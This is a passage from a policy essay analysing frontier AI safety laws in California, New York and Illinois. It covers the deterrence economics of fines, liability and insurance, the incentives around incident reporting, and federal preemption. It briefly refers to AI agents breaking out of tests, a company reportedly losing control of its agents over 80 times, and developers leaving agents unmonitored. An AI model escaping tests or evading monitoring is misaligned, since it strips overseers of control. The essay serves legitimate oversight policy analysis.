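The earlier example of two developers and a costly safety measure can show what these penalties would do. A developer earns $4 billion a year more by skipping the measure than by following the guideline, whatever its rival does.

Suppose the law imposes a fine of 20 for skipping the guidelines. If inspectors catch a quarter of the developers that skip, the fine costs each of them 5 on average, and a developer does better by following the guidelines. If inspectors catch only a tenth, the average cost is 2, and the developer still does better by skipping. The fine starts to deter at a 20% chance of detection. A government with poor inspectors could raise the fine, but a company worth 100 can't pay more than 100. If its chance of being caught is below 4%, no fine is large enough to deter it.

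Real fines are far below 20. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.001 in these units, so a developer would have to commit 4,000 separate violations, and be caught for every one, for the fines to cancel its gain. The European maximum is only 0.42 for a developer that skips the guidelines and has revenue of 14. Fines of this size can still enforce cheap duties. If a developer has a 50% chance of being caught, a $1 million fine deters it from skipping any report that would cost less than $500,000 to write. Such fines will get safety frameworks published, but the money alone will not persuade a company to delay an important model.

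A regulator with the power to hold back a release could keep the model off the market until the developer had taken the measure. This would directly remove the head start a developer gains by skipping it, with no need to calculate a fine. The regulator would still need good inspectors, since a developer could otherwise falsely claim to have done the work.

Liability looks stronger at first. Suppose a disaster also costs outsiders 2,000. Skipping the measure raises the chance of disaster by two percentage points, so a developer liable for all of the outsiders' losses would pay an extra 40 on average, ten times what it gains by skipping. Even a developer that cares only about profit should then follow the guideline.

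But the developer has only 100 to lose, and the disaster would already take all of it. It can therefore ignore a damages award of another 2,000, and it still earns 4 more by skipping the guidelines. So liability is useful against accidents a company can survive, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, but weak against the disasters that worry people most.

Compulsory insurance could restore some of the lost incentive, but no single insurer is likely to sell the 200 of cover needed to offset the gain from skipping. American nuclear operators handle a similar problem by pooling. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each must contribute after a serious accident at any plant, making about $16 billion available in total. A pool that size would add only about 0.3 to the cost of skipping in the example, but it would also give each member a reason to watch the others.

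So for the largest risks, legislators should focus mostly on penalties that apply before any harm. A company that is fined for leaving its agents unmonitored is still solvent and can pay, and nobody has to prove that the agents would have caused a disaster. These penalties require more inspection, because an unmonitored test leaves no victim to complain. Developers have a reason to accept this, since two developers each earn more when both follow the guidelines.

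### Weak tests and more paperwork

All of this holds only if the measure works. A law that required a useless test would make both developers pay for it and might leave their staff less time for more useful work. Han and colleagues found that blanket punishment can also do harm where the danger is low.

SB 53 avoids prescribing tests, but some of its definitions could become outdated. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is exempt, however dangerous it is, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. The law partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can adopt those recommendations, though, and New York's rule-writing office may act faster. A good arrangement would put the duty in the statute and the test in a rule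 that expires unless the regulator renews it.

Regulation is more likely to fail by creating paperwork than by requiring a bad test. SB 53 requires a report with each new model, and part of that report lists details such as the languages the model supports and a way to contact the company. This information is harmless, but it doesn't stop an agent from breaking out of a test. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations could also become a "checkbox exercise" unless it was clear who was responsible for what.

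Auditors in Illinois must judge whether a developer substantially complies with the Act and assess its internal controls. A developer could pass with well-documented controls that often fail, as some certified chemical companies may have done. To prevent this, auditors could report how many of the year's high-risk tests ran without monitoring and how many alerts staff ignored.

### Smaller developers

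All three states use a size threshold to spare small companies. A frontier model developer below California's threshold only has to publish a basic report on each model and notify the state of critical incidents. Even these duties are weaker than they look, because the clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the threshold, so a large company can't get below it by moving its model into a small subsidiary.

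California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require another law. If that law based its duties on a model's abilities, a public body could run the first round of tests for free. Small companies would then pay for further work only if their model proved dangerous. That body would need a much larger budget than CAISI has now.

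### Will companies disclose less?

OpenAI published a fairly detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, and LASST then quoted it in its lawsuit. The next company to have such an incident may publish less detail. SB 53 could have a similar effect, because it punishes misleading statements about a safety framework but mostly leaves companies free to say nothing. Its good-faith exception reduces this risk but does not remove it.

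The reporting rules create a worse incentive, because their deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering a critical incident, and one in New York has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that never monitors its agents may never discover an incident, and then it has nothing to report. A careful company has more to disclose and more to be sued over. This is the best argument for OpenAI's August proposal, which would make monitoring itself a duty.

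Legislators can also make it less risky for developers to report problems honestly. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the public records and has the state publish only anonymous totals. American aviation offers stronger protection: since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system have generally avoided penalties for them. AI developers could get similar protection for near misses, but not for hiding an incident or ignoring the same warning twice. The public would lose some detail, so investigators should still publish the causes of serious cases.

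### Discretion, politics and fifty states

The power to stop a release is the most effective power in the example and the easiest to abuse. An official who can pull a company's best product within a day, under unpublished criteria, can do so to punish a critic or help a friend. The export-control action against Anthropic shows this danger even if the officials involved had no such motive. Other developers saw how quickly the government could act, and they may now think carefully before criticising it.

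Good procedure would limit abuse of this power without removing it. A statute could list the dangers that justify holding a model back, set a deadline for the decision, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court. It could also give the decision to a board whose members the President cannot dismiss at will, though the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's freedom to create such boards. These protections take time, so the government would probably still need an emergency power lasting perhaps 30 days.

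Politics also affects whether state laws survive. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", which he wanted instead of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). So far the state laws have not differed much. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the same firm argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a national standard in practice, because developers release their models everywhere.

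The remaining differences are easy for developers to manage. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the reporting deadlines in both New York and California. The complaint about conflicting state laws will become much more serious if one state requires something another forbids, or if twenty states each require a separate audit. A federal law at least as strict as the present state laws would solve the problem, but a federal law that overrode them without replacing them would remove most of the binding duties that American developers now have.

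### Developers abroad

A country can bind a foreign developer most easily by controlling access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the European Union, wherever the model was trained, and the RAISE Act covers models deployed or operated in New York. A Chinese company that wants European business therefore has a reason to comply. But no Chinese company was among the first to sign the European code. A Chinese company that only publishes its weights for download also has few customers to lose and perhaps no local assets for a court to seize.

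American developers cite foreign competition as an argument against strict rules at home. The argument is stronger against a long delay before release, which could let a foreign rival catch up, than against a duty to monitor tests or report break-ins, which would slow a leading developer very little. Governments could also put some duties on the cloud companies and websites that host foreign models. Those duties would affect businesses that use the models openly, but not a criminal who has already downloaded one.

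### What early enforcement could settle

From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish yearly totals of the critical incidents it has reviewed. If Bonta is right that one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the state's first report lists only one or two incidents from the whole industry, then the legal definition of a critical incident leaves out most of what people want to know. A larger total would suggest that companies report more than the law requires.

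Researchers can already test whether SB 53 is making companies' promises vaguer. They could compare each company's framework from before the law with the current version, counting the steps that have a named test, a date and a consequence. The published justifications would help them tell whether a company made a change because a test was poor or to avoid legal trouble. If specific promises are disappearing, legislators should set minimum contents for a framework.

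Establishing whether the law changes conduct is harder. There are only about five leading developers, too few for the kind of statistical comparison that economists made between thousands of chemical plants. Auditors could instead compare the same companies before and after a duty took effect. Suppose they picked 200 promised safety steps at random from the year before and found that staff had missed 20, then picked 200 from the year after and found 4 missed. A fall that large would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. The auditors would need records from before the duty, so states should require developers to keep them now.

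The California lawsuits may determine whether general law already requires developers to monitor dangerous tests. If a judge orders monitoring and OpenAI's rivals then adopt it, liability will have achieved something that OpenAI's staff could not by warning their executives. If the cases take years and companies publish less about their failures in the meantime, legislators would have good reason to prefer compulsory confidential reports and inspections.
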